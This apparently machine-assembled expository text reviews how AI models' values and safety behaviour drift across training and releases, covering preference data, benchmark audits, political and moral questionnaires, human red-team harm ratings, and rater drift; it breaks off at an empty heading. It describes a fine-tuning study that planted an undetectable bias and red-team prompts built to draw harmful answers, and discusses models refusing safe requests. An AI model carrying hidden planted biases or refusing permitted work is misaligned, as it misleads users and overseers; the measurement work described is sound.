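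The contrast in a preference dataset also depends on which value is measured. *Value Drifts* found little contrast on political topics in HH-RLHF, but *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed seven preference collections, found a clear preference about harm in the same data. Answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often. The paper found the opposite tendency in data from LMArena, a public chatbot comparison site, where answers that refused a request won 31 points less often. Mixing the two collections could therefore produce a small average gap that hides two strong preferences.

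Movva and colleagues first identify how the two answers in a pair differ, then estimate which differences predict the label while holding length constant. The first step matters because a labeler's bias toward caution can't affect the label if both answers are equally cautious. Controlling for length shows whether the labeler favors caution itself or just longer answers, which may happen to be more cautious. Developers should still report the gap without this control, because a model can learn caution from the pairs even if the labeler favored only length.

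### From a gap to a forecast

Bhalla and colleagues tested how well a gap in the labels predicts how far the next model will move. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable features, to measure how much more or less common each feature was in the Dolci dataset's chosen answers than in its rejected ones. After training Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs, they compared these differences with the changes in the model's answers. The differences explained 90 percent of the variation across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), but 58 percent when the researchers made separate predictions for particular kinds of prompts. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so predictions for unfamiliar prompts might be worse.

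Training on one value can also change others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models separately on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, with 4,000 pairs per value and a clear gap in each pair. They then measured how each model's behavior changed on 66 values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). The best method based on internal activity reached 0.45, and no such similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89. A developer who measures only the gap in caution could therefore miss a change in honesty, for example.

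The text may not show the bias. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on examples that had been screened to remove any apparent connection to Ronald Reagan. The share of answers naming Reagan as the model's favorite leader rose from 9.4 to 98.4 percent, although neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o had found anything suspicious in the data. The researchers' method for predicting such shifts adds the average internal activity from the training data to the untrained model while it answers. It predicted a rise to only 22 percent, and for New York City it predicted a rise in preference when training caused a steep fall. They also picked the best result from a range of strengths, which makes the method look more accurate than it would be in real use. Although the study used fine-tuning examples rather than preference pairs, it shows that a value gap of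 zero in the text doesn't prove that the data is safe.

Training on preference pairs can make a model less safe even when the chosen answers are correctly measured as safer than the rejected ones. This happened when researchers trained an Olmo model on harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, probably because even the chosen answers were riskier than what the model would have written itself. Scoring the current model's own answers alongside each pair would reveal this problem before training.

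### One classifier as the measuring scale

Almost every result in *Value Drifts* depends on GPT-4o, which reworded and filtered the questions and classified the answers. Its classifications matched the researchers' in 92 of 100 cases, which is reassuring for a shift as large as 0.38. But with so few cases, the true agreement rate could be from about 85 to 96 percent, and the rate doesn't show whether the errors favored one stance.

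Bhatia and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's 93.4 percent of the time. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of GPT-4o produced the main findings. But if every mismatch went in the same direction, the share of answers assigned to a stance would differ by 6.6 percentage points between the two classifiers, about 13 times a half-point drift.

As with Kaplan's judge, GPT-4o's errors cancel only if they stay constant across checkpoints. This is a particular concern at the start of fine-tuning, when a pretrained model may ramble instead of answering and its stance is hard to classify. People could check for changing errors by labeling a separate sample of answers from each checkpoint. With 100 answers per checkpoint, they would notice only a large change in GPT-4o's accuracy, so a claim about slow drift would need much larger samples.

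## Auditing values and safety across successive model releases

To track values through a training run, Bhatia and colleagues needed copies of the model from the middle of training. Outsiders rarely get those, so they can usually test only the released models, by putting the same questions to each version. A release may include many labeling rounds, so a bias of half a point per round could add up to 5 points after ten rounds. But a release also changes many other things, and scores often move by more than 5 points anyway.

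### Twelve models from four open lines

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive releases from each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). All 12 models answered the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social stereotypes, ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless statements about groups of people, and XSTest tests whether models refuse safe requests. Each item came in three wordings, and a model's score was its share of correct answers, averaged over the wordings.

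The *Score Drift Rate* is the change between two neighboring releases, in percentage points:

Score Drift Rate = 100 × (newer release's score − older release's score)

Qwen's ToxiGen score fell from 71.3 to 66.0 to 61.7 percent over three successive releases, which gives Score Drift Rates of −5.3 and −4.3 points. Measuring four model lines on five benchmarks, with two release-to-release steps per line, gives 40 such changes. Their average size, ignoring the signs, was 8.00 points.

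Chance accounts for some of that. To estimate how much, Fan and colleagues simulated releases that did not differ. For each line, benchmark and wording, they pooled the three releases' answers into a single rate of correct answers, then used that rate to draw random scores for all three. Over 5,000 repetitions, the average absolute change was 2.22 points, and it exceeded 3.30 in only one repetition in a thousand. The real changes were 3.6 times as large as the simulated ones.

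The researchers didn't run any model twice, so they used a simulation in place of a null test. It treats the answers to the three wordings of each item as independent. In the worst case, a model would answer all three identically. Each score would then contain 200 independent answers instead of 600, and the expected noise would rise by a factor of √3 to about 3.8 points, still less than half of 8.00. But reusing the same items for every release reduces the noise. Fan and colleagues therefore present the ratio of 3.6 as a description, not as a significance test. They kept only the totals for each test, so nobody can count how many answers flipped in each direction.

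The data strongly support their narrow conclusion that nobody should carry a safety score over from one release to the next without measuring again. That conclusion doesn't establish whether the scores were moving in a consistent direction.

### Large changes without a common direction

Of the 40 changes, 19 were declines (47.5 percent). The table gives both changes for each line and benchmark, in points, calculated from the published scores:

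| | TruthfulQA | BBQ | ToxiGen | CrowS-Pairs | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | −2.0, +11.0 | +15.5, +7.2 | +9.5, +13.0 | −0.6, −4.0 | +13.6, +9.5 |
| Qwen | +8.8, −26.6 | +24.3, −22.0 | −5.3, −4.3 | +7.8, −3.8 | −8.7, −1.8 |
| Mistral | +0.4, −1.2 | +6.5, +5.1 | −5.2, +6.5 | −3.0, +5.8 | −3.3, +0.4 |
| Gemma | −9.6, −5.5 | −1.4, +34.7 | +5.6, +1.5 | −4.3, +6.3 | +13.6, −0.8 |

An average of absolute changes doesn't show whether a score keeps moving in the same direction. Qwen's BBQ score rose by 24.3 points and then fell by 22.0, ending almost where it began, but it adds 46.3 points to the absolute total. Yi's ToxiGen score rose both times, by a total of 22.5 points, and adds less than half as much to the absolute total.

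A small, steady drift would barely show up in the average absolute change. If sampling noise alone produces an average absolute change of 2.22 points, adding half a point in the same direction to every change raises that average only to about 2.26. The signed average would rise from zero to 0.5.

The 40 signed changes average +2.3 points. Three quarters of that rise comes from BBQ, and without it the average is +0.7. Over two releases, the 20 series changed by +4.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 13.5. The standard error is therefore about 1.5 points per release, so the +2.3 average isn't clearly different from zero.

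By the same arithmetic, the minimum detectable drift is about 4.2 points per release, and only if all four lines drift together on all five benchmarks. A company tracking only its own line on five such benchmarks could reliably detect a common drift of about 8 points per release, so it could easily miss the 5 points from ten biased rounds. Detecting half a point per release would require about 1,400 series of three releases. All of these figures are optimistic because they treat the series as independent, even though the same 12 models produced all of them.

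#### How often a score moved the same way twice

Another way to look for a trend is to count the series that moved in the same direction twice. Nine of the 20 did, with five rising and four falling.

Chance alone produces many such runs. If a line's scores varied randomly around a fixed level, the three scores would be equally likely to come in any of six orders. Two of those orders are a steady rise and a steady fall, so a third of the series, or 6.7 of 20, should move the same way twice. In a random walk, where each release's score moves an independent random step from the last, half of the series, or 10 of 20, should do so. Nine is between these two figures and is consistent with either. Even random variation around a fixed level would produce nine or more about 19 percent of the time.

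Three releases are too few to establish a trend in any single series. If a series is only noise around a fixed level, an unbroken rise or fall happens by chance one time in 12 over four releases and one time in 60 over five. If it is a random walk, the chance doesn't drop below 5 percent until seven releases, when it is one in 32. Few model lines keep the same name, size and purpose for seven releases.

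### What the scores measured

Fan and colleagues used four benchmarks, and only TruthfulQA was close to its usual form. For ToxiGen and XSTest, the models answered yes or no, and a program compared their answers with labels derived from the dataset by a fixed rule. This makes the two tests somewhat more like labeling than the originals are. But accuracy, like a disagreement rate, doesn't show whether a model has become stricter or more lenient, so Qwen's 10.5-point drop on XSTest over three releases could reflect either.

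A change in writing style could also affect the scores. One of the three wordings asked the model to reason first, and the program took the last option letter in the reply as the answer. Replies stopped after 64 tokens, so a newer model that reasons for longer might be cut off before it reaches its answer, and the program might then pick up a letter from the middle of the reasoning. This could partly explain why Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 51.3 to 24.7 percent.

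Model size changed in three of the eight steps. Yi went from 6 to 9 billion parameters at its third release, while Gemma went from 7 to 9 and then 12 billion. Size doesn't explain most of the movement, since the average absolute change was 7.68 points in the steps where size stayed constant and 8.54 in the three where it changed. Qwen and Mistral stayed at 7 billion parameters, but Qwen's scores moved by 11.3 points on average and Mistral's by 3.7.

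All of these models are small and fairly old, and the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies now use as labelers.

### Political answers, week by week

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two snapshots each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large differences between versions of each model. Two snapshots can reveal a change, but more frequent measurements can also show when it happened.

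*Changing Tunes* (2026) asked leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions on 12 topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers were mostly neutral but moved to the right over time. The shift was small overall, larger for some topics and models, and often coincided with a new version, which suggests that the answers changed at releases more than they drifted continuously. *Changing Tunes* also shows the direction of the change, which the average in *The Moving Target* does not.

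The models also hedged more over the weeks, which may explain part of the shift. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers lean left and 10 percent lean right, a balance of 20 points to the left. If the model starts to hedge on half of each, the shares fall to 15 and 5 percent, and the balance is 10 points to the left. The average has moved right without any new right-leaning answers. An audit that reports left, right and neutral shares separately would show this.

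Daily readings give a better estimate of the noise. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), several chatbots repeatedly scored presidential actions and proposed reforms in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. Drift is again measured as an average absolute difference, here between answers given a set number of days apart. This difference is already well above zero after one day, mostly because the answers vary at random. For the presidential actions, it was only 0.06 to 0.14 points larger after 25 days than after one day for most models. Mistral's rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, largely because its provider changed the system once mid-month. Comparing the 25-day difference with the one-day difference removes most of the noise from an absolute measure, but it doesn't show the direction of the drift.

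Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a more reassuring result from a less frequent audit, which gave seven chatbots quizzes that place people on a partisan scale. Apart from Grok, the chatbots had not changed significantly in response to the shifting politics in Washington. This doesn't contradict *Changing Tunes*, because a short quiz could easily miss a shift that was small even over 200 questions. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also repeatedly refused to answer, and the quizzes can't place a model on the scale without its answers.

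An audit's results also depend on the tone of its questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* tested the company's models on 100 topics with about 500 prompts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted. The models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. An audit with only neutral questions would be unlikely to detect a change in how models respond to charged ones.

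Researchers also have to collect the answers while a model is available. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for daily or weekly monitoring because scholars usually can't find out afterward what a chatbot would have told people before an election. A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one bias in a model's moral answers halved within seven weeks, although the recorded version was the same and reasoning was off. When identical prompts were repeated two to four weeks apart, Claude's answers agreed 97.5 to 98.8 percent of the time. Agreement for one GPT model was only 85.6 percent over a few days, so each model needs its own estimate of noise.

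### Moral values across generations

The largest value audit, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models across 625 scenarios. It converted the answers into scores on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, power and benevolence. It then compared the models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey.

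The researchers conclude that values become more tightly concentrated from one generation to the next in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Their evidence is a set of maps on which each model's answers form a cloud, and the clouds shrink from GPT-2 to GPT-5. But their own figures for several GPT models tell a less tidy story. *Dispersion* is the spread of a model's value scores, and distance is how far its average lies from the human average:

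| | Dispersion | Distance from human average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |

GPT-5's answers are the most spread out of the four, and the distance from human answers goes up and down across the models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which are newer still, have the highest dispersions of the models listed, at 0.480 and 0.453. The decrease in spread may mostly reflect the difference between GPT-2, a plain text predictor, and later models trained as assistants. The study's comparison of models before and after instruction tuning fits this explanation, because tuning alone reduced the spread.

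Stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement, ranked first in all four of these GPT models. The 150,000 queries make each model's average very precise, but any trend across releases still rests on only four data points.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that most models differed from people in the same direction, judging cruelty and unfairness more harshly and disloyalty and disobedience less harshly. Kirgis had 21 models from six companies rate 116 short scenes of wrongdoing from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one scene a student copies a classmate's answers, and in another an employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year. Kirgis then subtracted the average rating given by a sample of Americans, so a positive gap means the model judged more harshly than they did. At almost every company, the larger and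 more capable models were further from the human average.

That comparison mixes model age with model size. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) has the same problem. It found newer and larger models more decisive about moral scenarios, but its examples compare a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The human ratings that Kirgis used date from 2015, so some of the gap could also come from changes in Americans' views since then.

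Other audits find that newer models change in different directions depending on the company. *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots* scored four chatbots on a scale of moral reasoning whose top level is reasoning from general principles instead of rules or approval. ChatGPT 5 scored higher at that level than ChatGPT 4o, while Claude 4.1 scored lower than Claude 4. Kaplan also cites Naser's study *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026).

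### Do questionnaire answers predict choices?

Many of these audits use questionnaires written for people. A common objection is that the values a model endorses in its answers may not predict what it does when two values conflict.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model first filled in a standard 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. It then answered 1,440 questions about conflicts, such as whether a government should watch all data traffic to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer expressed a value, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared each value's standing in the two settings:

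| Value | Average shift from questionnaire to conflicts | Models shifting that way |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence (care for people close by) | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism (care for all people and nature) | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Across the ten values, an average of 7.8 of the 10 models shifted in the majority direction. If each model had shifted at random, the average would have been 6.2, so the pattern is real but exceeds chance by only 1.6 models. The models split evenly on achievement and security.

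The choice of conflicts could have affected these results, since a value looks weaker when it is set against stronger values. But it can't be the whole explanation, because tradition and conformity were set against the same three values and moved in opposite directions. The judge was reasonably good, since its ratings agreed with those of three students about as well as the students' ratings agreed with one another.

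A model can also give inconsistent answers to different moral questionnaires. Kirgis cites Nunes and colleagues (2024), who gave models one questionnaire about which considerations matter morally and another about how wrong particular acts are, and found significant inconsistencies between the answers.

The objection has less force for a drift audit. If a questionnaire always overstates universalism by half a point, the error cancels when two releases answer the same questionnaire, just as a judge's constant bias does. The gap between answers and choices distorts the comparison only if it changes from one release to the next. The ten models in the conflict study include older and newer versions from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, so the data could show whether a change in questionnaire answers goes along with a similar change in choices. That would be a far better test of a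 drift audit than the average gap.

#### When wording looks like a change in values

In at least one case, the error did not cancel. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person and save several. The reasoning model o1-mini chose to divert it more often than GPT-4o did, which raised the possibility that better reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

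Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four newer models and several wordings. GPT-4o's low rate came from refusals, because the original prompt asked for advice ("Should I...?") and triggered the model's safety training. All four models gave mostly utilitarian answers when asked "Is it morally permissible...?" The reasoning models did tend to be more utilitarian in a second dilemma, where saving the group means pushing someone off a footbridge, though they often refused to answer. So the apparent change in values was partly a difference in when models refuse.

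Wording affects other dilemmas as well. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues that tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas, each with two defensible options. The models chose truth over loyalty 93 percent of the time, but leading models gave matching answers to different wordings of the same dilemma only 60 to 80 percent of the time. An audit should therefore use several wordings of each dilemma and keep them the same for every release.

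Instructions can move the answers much further. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also asked each model to argue for one side or the other of a conflict. For 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model argued for it, lower with no assigned side, and lowest when the model argued against it. By contrast, Lee et al. (2026), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, found that models playing randomly assigned characters continued to favor avoiding harm and being fair, whichever character they played. The two results are compatible because an explicit instruction to take a side is much stronger than a change of character, and a model can follow it while still having a default that an audit can track.

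These tests don't involve one model labeling another's answers. A developer worried about a labeler would learn more by having each release choose between paired replies, including pairs where one reply is more cautious and the other more helpful, and recording which kind it tends to choose. This directly measures the labels that would be used in training, rather than inferring them from a questionnaire.

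### Why a release audit can't single out AI labels

If a new release refuses more often or calls more text harmful, AI-generated labels are only one possible cause. Fan and colleagues list changes in the pretraining text, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, model size, tokenizer and chat template, and add that some benchmark items may have leaked into training. They don't try to separate these causes because that would require intermediate versions the companies haven't published. The human labelers and the written policy may have changed too.

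The cause of a change is hard to infer from its timing, because everything in a release reaches users on the same day. Finding the same direction of change at several companies doesn't settle the cause either. The pattern Kirgis found is consistent with companies training on one another's outputs, but also with larger models and similar pretraining text. Kirgis notes that the differences between companies are consistent with differences in fine-tuning and human feedback, but does not claim to know which stage of training caused them.

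In an earlier experiment on ChatGPT, *“Turning right”?*, Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu found that later versions gave more right-leaning answers. They report that the shift was not directly linked to changes in the training datasets, but acknowledge that they could not isolate every outside cause. OpenAI doesn't publish those datasets in full, so outsiders can rule out little, and the experiment is weak evidence for or against any particular cause of the shift.

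Human ratings of both releases' answers would show whether the new release's answers are more harmful, but not why. To find the cause, a developer again needs a second copy of the new model, trained on labels from the round-zero labeler. If the new release refuses 3 percentage points more often than the old release, and the copy refuses 2.6 points more often than the old release, the newer labels account for about 0.4 of the 3 points.

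The same comparison can detect drift that the release audit misses. If drift in the labels raised a model's refusal rate by 3 points and new pretraining text lowered it by 3 points, the two releases would score the same.

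## Two human panels rating two generations of models

An automated audit can show that a new release answers differently, but not whether people would find its answers more harmful. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) used human judgments. The researchers, from the data company Appen, sent 726 prompts to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. They later sent the same prompts to their successors, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni.

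Twenty-six specialists wrote the prompts to draw out harmful answers about illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. Half of the prompts were text only, and the other half made equivalent requests using an image. Each model answered every prompt once, giving 2,904 answers per phase. Seventeen annotators rated the first phase's answers and 12 rated the second's, on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written each answer. Nearly all annotators rated nearly all the answers in their phase, so the 82,256 ratings average about 16 per answer in the first phase and 12 in the second.

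### How the ratings changed in each family

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts to get a harmful answer that succeed:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

Raters often disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. The rates that Ford and colleagues publish generally match the share of individual ratings of 2 or higher, so even one person's "mildly harmful" adds to the rate. GPT-5, for example, received 8,712 ratings, and 2,318 of them were 2 or higher, which is 26.6 percent. The table gives this share for every model, and also the share of severe ratings (4 or 5), both calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix:

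| Family | Harmful, older model | Harmful, newer model | Severe, older model | Severe, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 19.2% | 26.6% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Claude | 10.7% | 19.1% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Pixtral | 62.4% | 54.9% | 37.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen | 38.6% | 33.9% | 20.5% | 18.2% |

The paper reports 9 percent for the older Claude model, but its counts work out to 10.7 percent, so Claude's rise is about 8 points, not the reported 10.

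Whether GPT got worse between generations depends on the measure. Mild ratings rose from 4 to 14 percent, but severe ones became rarer and the average rating fell slightly, from 1.49 to 1.46. Claude's newer model did worse on both measures, and the newer Pixtral and Qwen models did better on both.

### Two incompatible figures for GPT-4o

The main text of the paper reports an overall rise of 8 points for GPT, but this contradicts the success rates it gives for the two models. Those rates go from 6.7 percent for GPT-4o to 27.4 percent for GPT-5 on prompts with images, and from 4.3 to 26.2 percent on text-only prompts, which would be a rise of more than 20 points in each case.

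The appendix supports the smaller rise. It puts GPT-4o's rate at 9 percent with images, 30 percent for text alone and 19 percent overall, in line with the counts of individual ratings. The figure of 6.7 percent probably comes from the report on the first phase, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025). That report lists 6.7 percent as a statistical model's estimate for GPT-4o across both kinds of prompt, and gives 19 percent as the raw rate.

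Such an estimate describes a typical prompt, which can be far from the average over all prompts. Suppose eight of ten prompts each have a 2 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, and the other two each have a 90 percent chance. The average chance is 19.6 percent, but averaging the log-odds, as this kind of statistical model does, gives about 6.5 percent. Either number is a fair summary, but comparing the typical-prompt figure for one model with the raw rate for its successor would show a rise even if the two behaved identically. The 4.3 percent for text-only prompts is harder to explain, since 30 percent of the ratings for those answers were 2 or higher.

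The rise from 19 to 27 percent is reliable as a description of the ratings. It came entirely from prompts with images, where the rate rose from 9 to 27 percent. For text-only prompts, the rate fell from 30 to 26 percent.

### How fewer refusals can raise measured harm

When annotators gave the lowest rating, they also marked whether the answer was a *default refusal*, a generic reply that declines to engage with the request. A refusal counts as harmless, so a model that stops refusing has more chances to write something harmful, even if it handles each request more carefully. Removing the refusals changes the results considerably:

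| Family | Refusals, older model | Refusals, newer model | Harmful among the rest, older | Harmful among the rest, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 62.8% | 0.4% | 51.8% | 26.7% |
| Claude | 12.9% | 1.4% | 12.2% | 19.4% |
| Pixtral | 2.1% | 0.8% | 63.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen | 31.1% | 40.0% | 56.1% | 56.5% |

When GPT-4o engaged with a request, raters judged its response harmful about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for GPT-5. Qwen's improvement disappears when refusals are excluded, because the newer model refused more often but did no better when it answered.

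This measure is also biased, because the two models answered different sets of requests. GPT-4o refused more of them, while GPT-5 answered nearly all, including many that may have been easy to answer safely. A fairer test would compare the models only on requests that both answered.

Claude's ratings rose with or without refusals. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm scores to frequent refusals, but their counts don't support this. GPT-4o and both Qwen models refused far more often than either Claude model.

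In the first phase, raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was a refusal or a harmless answer. The second panel may have defined refusals more narrowly, but that can hardly explain why GPT's refusal rate fell from 63 to 0.4 percent, since the same panel marked 40 percent of Qwen Omni's answers as refusals.

### Allowing for strict and lenient raters

Some people see harm more readily than others. Ford and colleagues allowed for this with a *mixed model*, a statistical method that estimates several sources of variation at once. It treats each rating as the result of an underlying impression of harm:

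impression = model's harmfulness + prompt's difficulty + rater's severity + chance

A stronger impression leads to a higher rating. If one annotator rates every model's answers higher than other annotators do, the method attributes the difference to that person's severity and does not change the models' estimates.

The raters' severity had a standard deviation of 0.60 on the log-odds scale. If an average rater had a 20 percent chance of calling an answer harmful, a rater one standard deviation stricter would have a 31 percent chance, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient would have a 12 percent chance. The researchers warn that the calculation did not fully converge, so all of its estimates are approximate.

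### A stricter panel looks like a worse model

The method can compare two raters only if they are linked by ratings of the same models. The analysis of refusals lists 29 participants, the sum of 17 and 12, so apparently nobody rated both generations. If the second panel was stricter on average, all four newer models would look more harmful than they are, and the mixed model could not detect this.

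Panels this small differ by chance even when they come from the same pool of people. The typical difference in average severity is

0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) ≈ 0.23

Differences between the two panels of raters explain nearly all of the uncertainty in the comparison between generations. The paper's standard errors are about 0.24 for that comparison and about 0.06 for comparisons within a phase. For a model with a rate of about 20 percent, a difference of 0.23 amounts to two or three percentage points. The minimum detectable drift is therefore about 7 points, however many prompts the raters see. Detecting a half-point drift this way would take roughly 3,000 raters in each panel.

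Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the mixed model's estimates give these changes in log-odds:

| Family | Change | Change divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +0.36 | 1.5 |
| Claude | +0.72 | 3.0 |
| Pixtral | −0.61 | −2.5 |
| Qwen | −0.34 | −1.4 |

The changes for GPT and Qwen could easily come from a difference between the panels. Those for Claude and Pixtral are larger than chance would usually produce, but the standard errors cover only chance. New instructions or different training for the second panel could have moved all four results further. (The appendix has a table that should compare the models' harmfulness directly, but its figures match the analysis of refusals.)

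Comparisons between model families are safer. A panel that was stricter overall would have raised all four results, so it can't explain why two rose and two fell. Claude became more harmful relative to Pixtral whichever panel was stricter. The same reasoning applies to GPT's different results with and without images, because the same people rated both kinds of answer. GPT-4o refused prompts with images much more often than text-only ones, so the disappearance of those refusals is a likely cause of the difference.

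Even this reasoning assumes that a strict rater is equally strict along the whole scale. The second panel may have differed from the first only in how readily it used "mildly harmful". That would most affect models with many borderline answers, and GPT-5 may be one of them. Pairs of raters gave its answers the same rating 62 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for GPT-4o. Across all models, the most common disagreement was between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful.

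### Giving old answers to new raters

Educational testing has the same problem. When an exam reuses an essay question, a rise in scores could mean better essays or more generous raters. In *trend scoring*, the new raters also score a sample of the old essays. An invented example shows how this would work for harm ratings:

| | Old model's answers | New model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old panel | 20% harmful | not rated |
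| New panel | 25% harmful | 27% harmful |

When the new panel re-scores the old answers, it rates them 5 points higher than the old panel did. The change of panel therefore accounts for 5 of the 7 points by which the new model seems worse, and the model accounts for the other 2.

In *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, Liao found that linking two versions of an exam without re-scoring the old written answers produced large errors. Having one person re-score them worked about as well as having two.

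Ford and colleagues could have afforded this method. Having the second panel re-score 200 answers from each older model would have added 9,600 ratings, an increase of 28 percent. If the gap between the two panels' ratings had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across answers, the average gap over those 800 answers would have a standard error of about half a point.

The number of prompts would then be the main limit. Twelve opinions about one answer are less informative than opinions about 12 different answers, and the mixed model largely ignores this, so its standard error of 0.06 within a phase is too optimistic. If the share of raters who find harm changes between the old and new models with a standard deviation of 40 points across prompts, then

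minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × 40 / √726 ≈ 4 points

Finding a half-point drift would take about 50,000 prompts.

#### Which old answers to re-score

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) warn in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report for the Educational Testing Service, that the choice of old answers can create a false shift. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 old answers, raters labeled 200 harmful and 800 harmless. Their standard hasn't changed, but people are never perfectly consistent. On a second reading, they label 80 percent of the first group (160) and 5 percent of the second (40) harmful, so the total is still 200.

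Suppose the team re-scores 100 answers of each kind to get plenty of harmful examples. The new panel labels 80 + 5 = 85 of the 200 answers harmful, down from 100, so it seems to be 7.5 points more lenient. The same effect probably exaggerated Perspective's change on RealToxicityPrompts.

In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, the usual paired tests gave far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of answers from each score level, but they worked properly when it kept the original proportions. The alternative is to compare the new scores with second scores that other raters gave during the original scoring, separately for each original score level. This kept the average false alarm rate at or below about 2 percent with every kind of sample. The first panel's 16 or so ratings per answer would supply plenty of second scores.

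Human raters can drift little under close supervision. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarizes a 2019 journal article on a large school testing program. Essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Judgments of harm probably drift more, because people agree less on the standard.

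### When clear cases become rare

A rater's standard can also change while they are rating. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 84 Harvard students approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments on people. The proposals had already been sorted into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, based on other people's ratings. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the rest, the unethical share began to fall after 96 proposals and ended at about 4 percent.

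The students who saw fewer unethical proposals began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. Students whose mix of proposals stayed the same kept rejecting ambiguous ones at the same rate.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler judgments. When blue dots became rare, students called more purple dots blue, and when threatening faces became rare, they saw more neutral faces as threatening. In the dot experiments, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned people, told them to be consistent or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

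#### Mixed results in later studies

Later attempts to repeat the findings have had mixed results. A researcher who commented in March 2026 on FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change*, which seeks partners for replications, had reproduced the first dot result from the original data. But the researcher's student did not find the effect in a new experiment with online participants.

Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, tested a related finding from 2022 that young women judge more bodies overweight after seeing many thin ones. It did not find the effect with 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original study. Clearer Thinking attributes this to the study's design, which rarely showed the ambiguous bodies that participants were most likely to judge differently, and does not treat the result as strong evidence against the effect.

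The effect also seems to depend on the material. Albrecht and Spektor note in their review, *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, that it appears in judgments of women's bodies but not men's. They also cite a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the rare category was extended to more extreme cases. In visual search, such as looking for one object among many, rarity usually has the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe a large body of work in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. A rater who scans long, mostly harmless answers for one dangerous detail may be in a similar position.

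### Panels that see milder and milder answers

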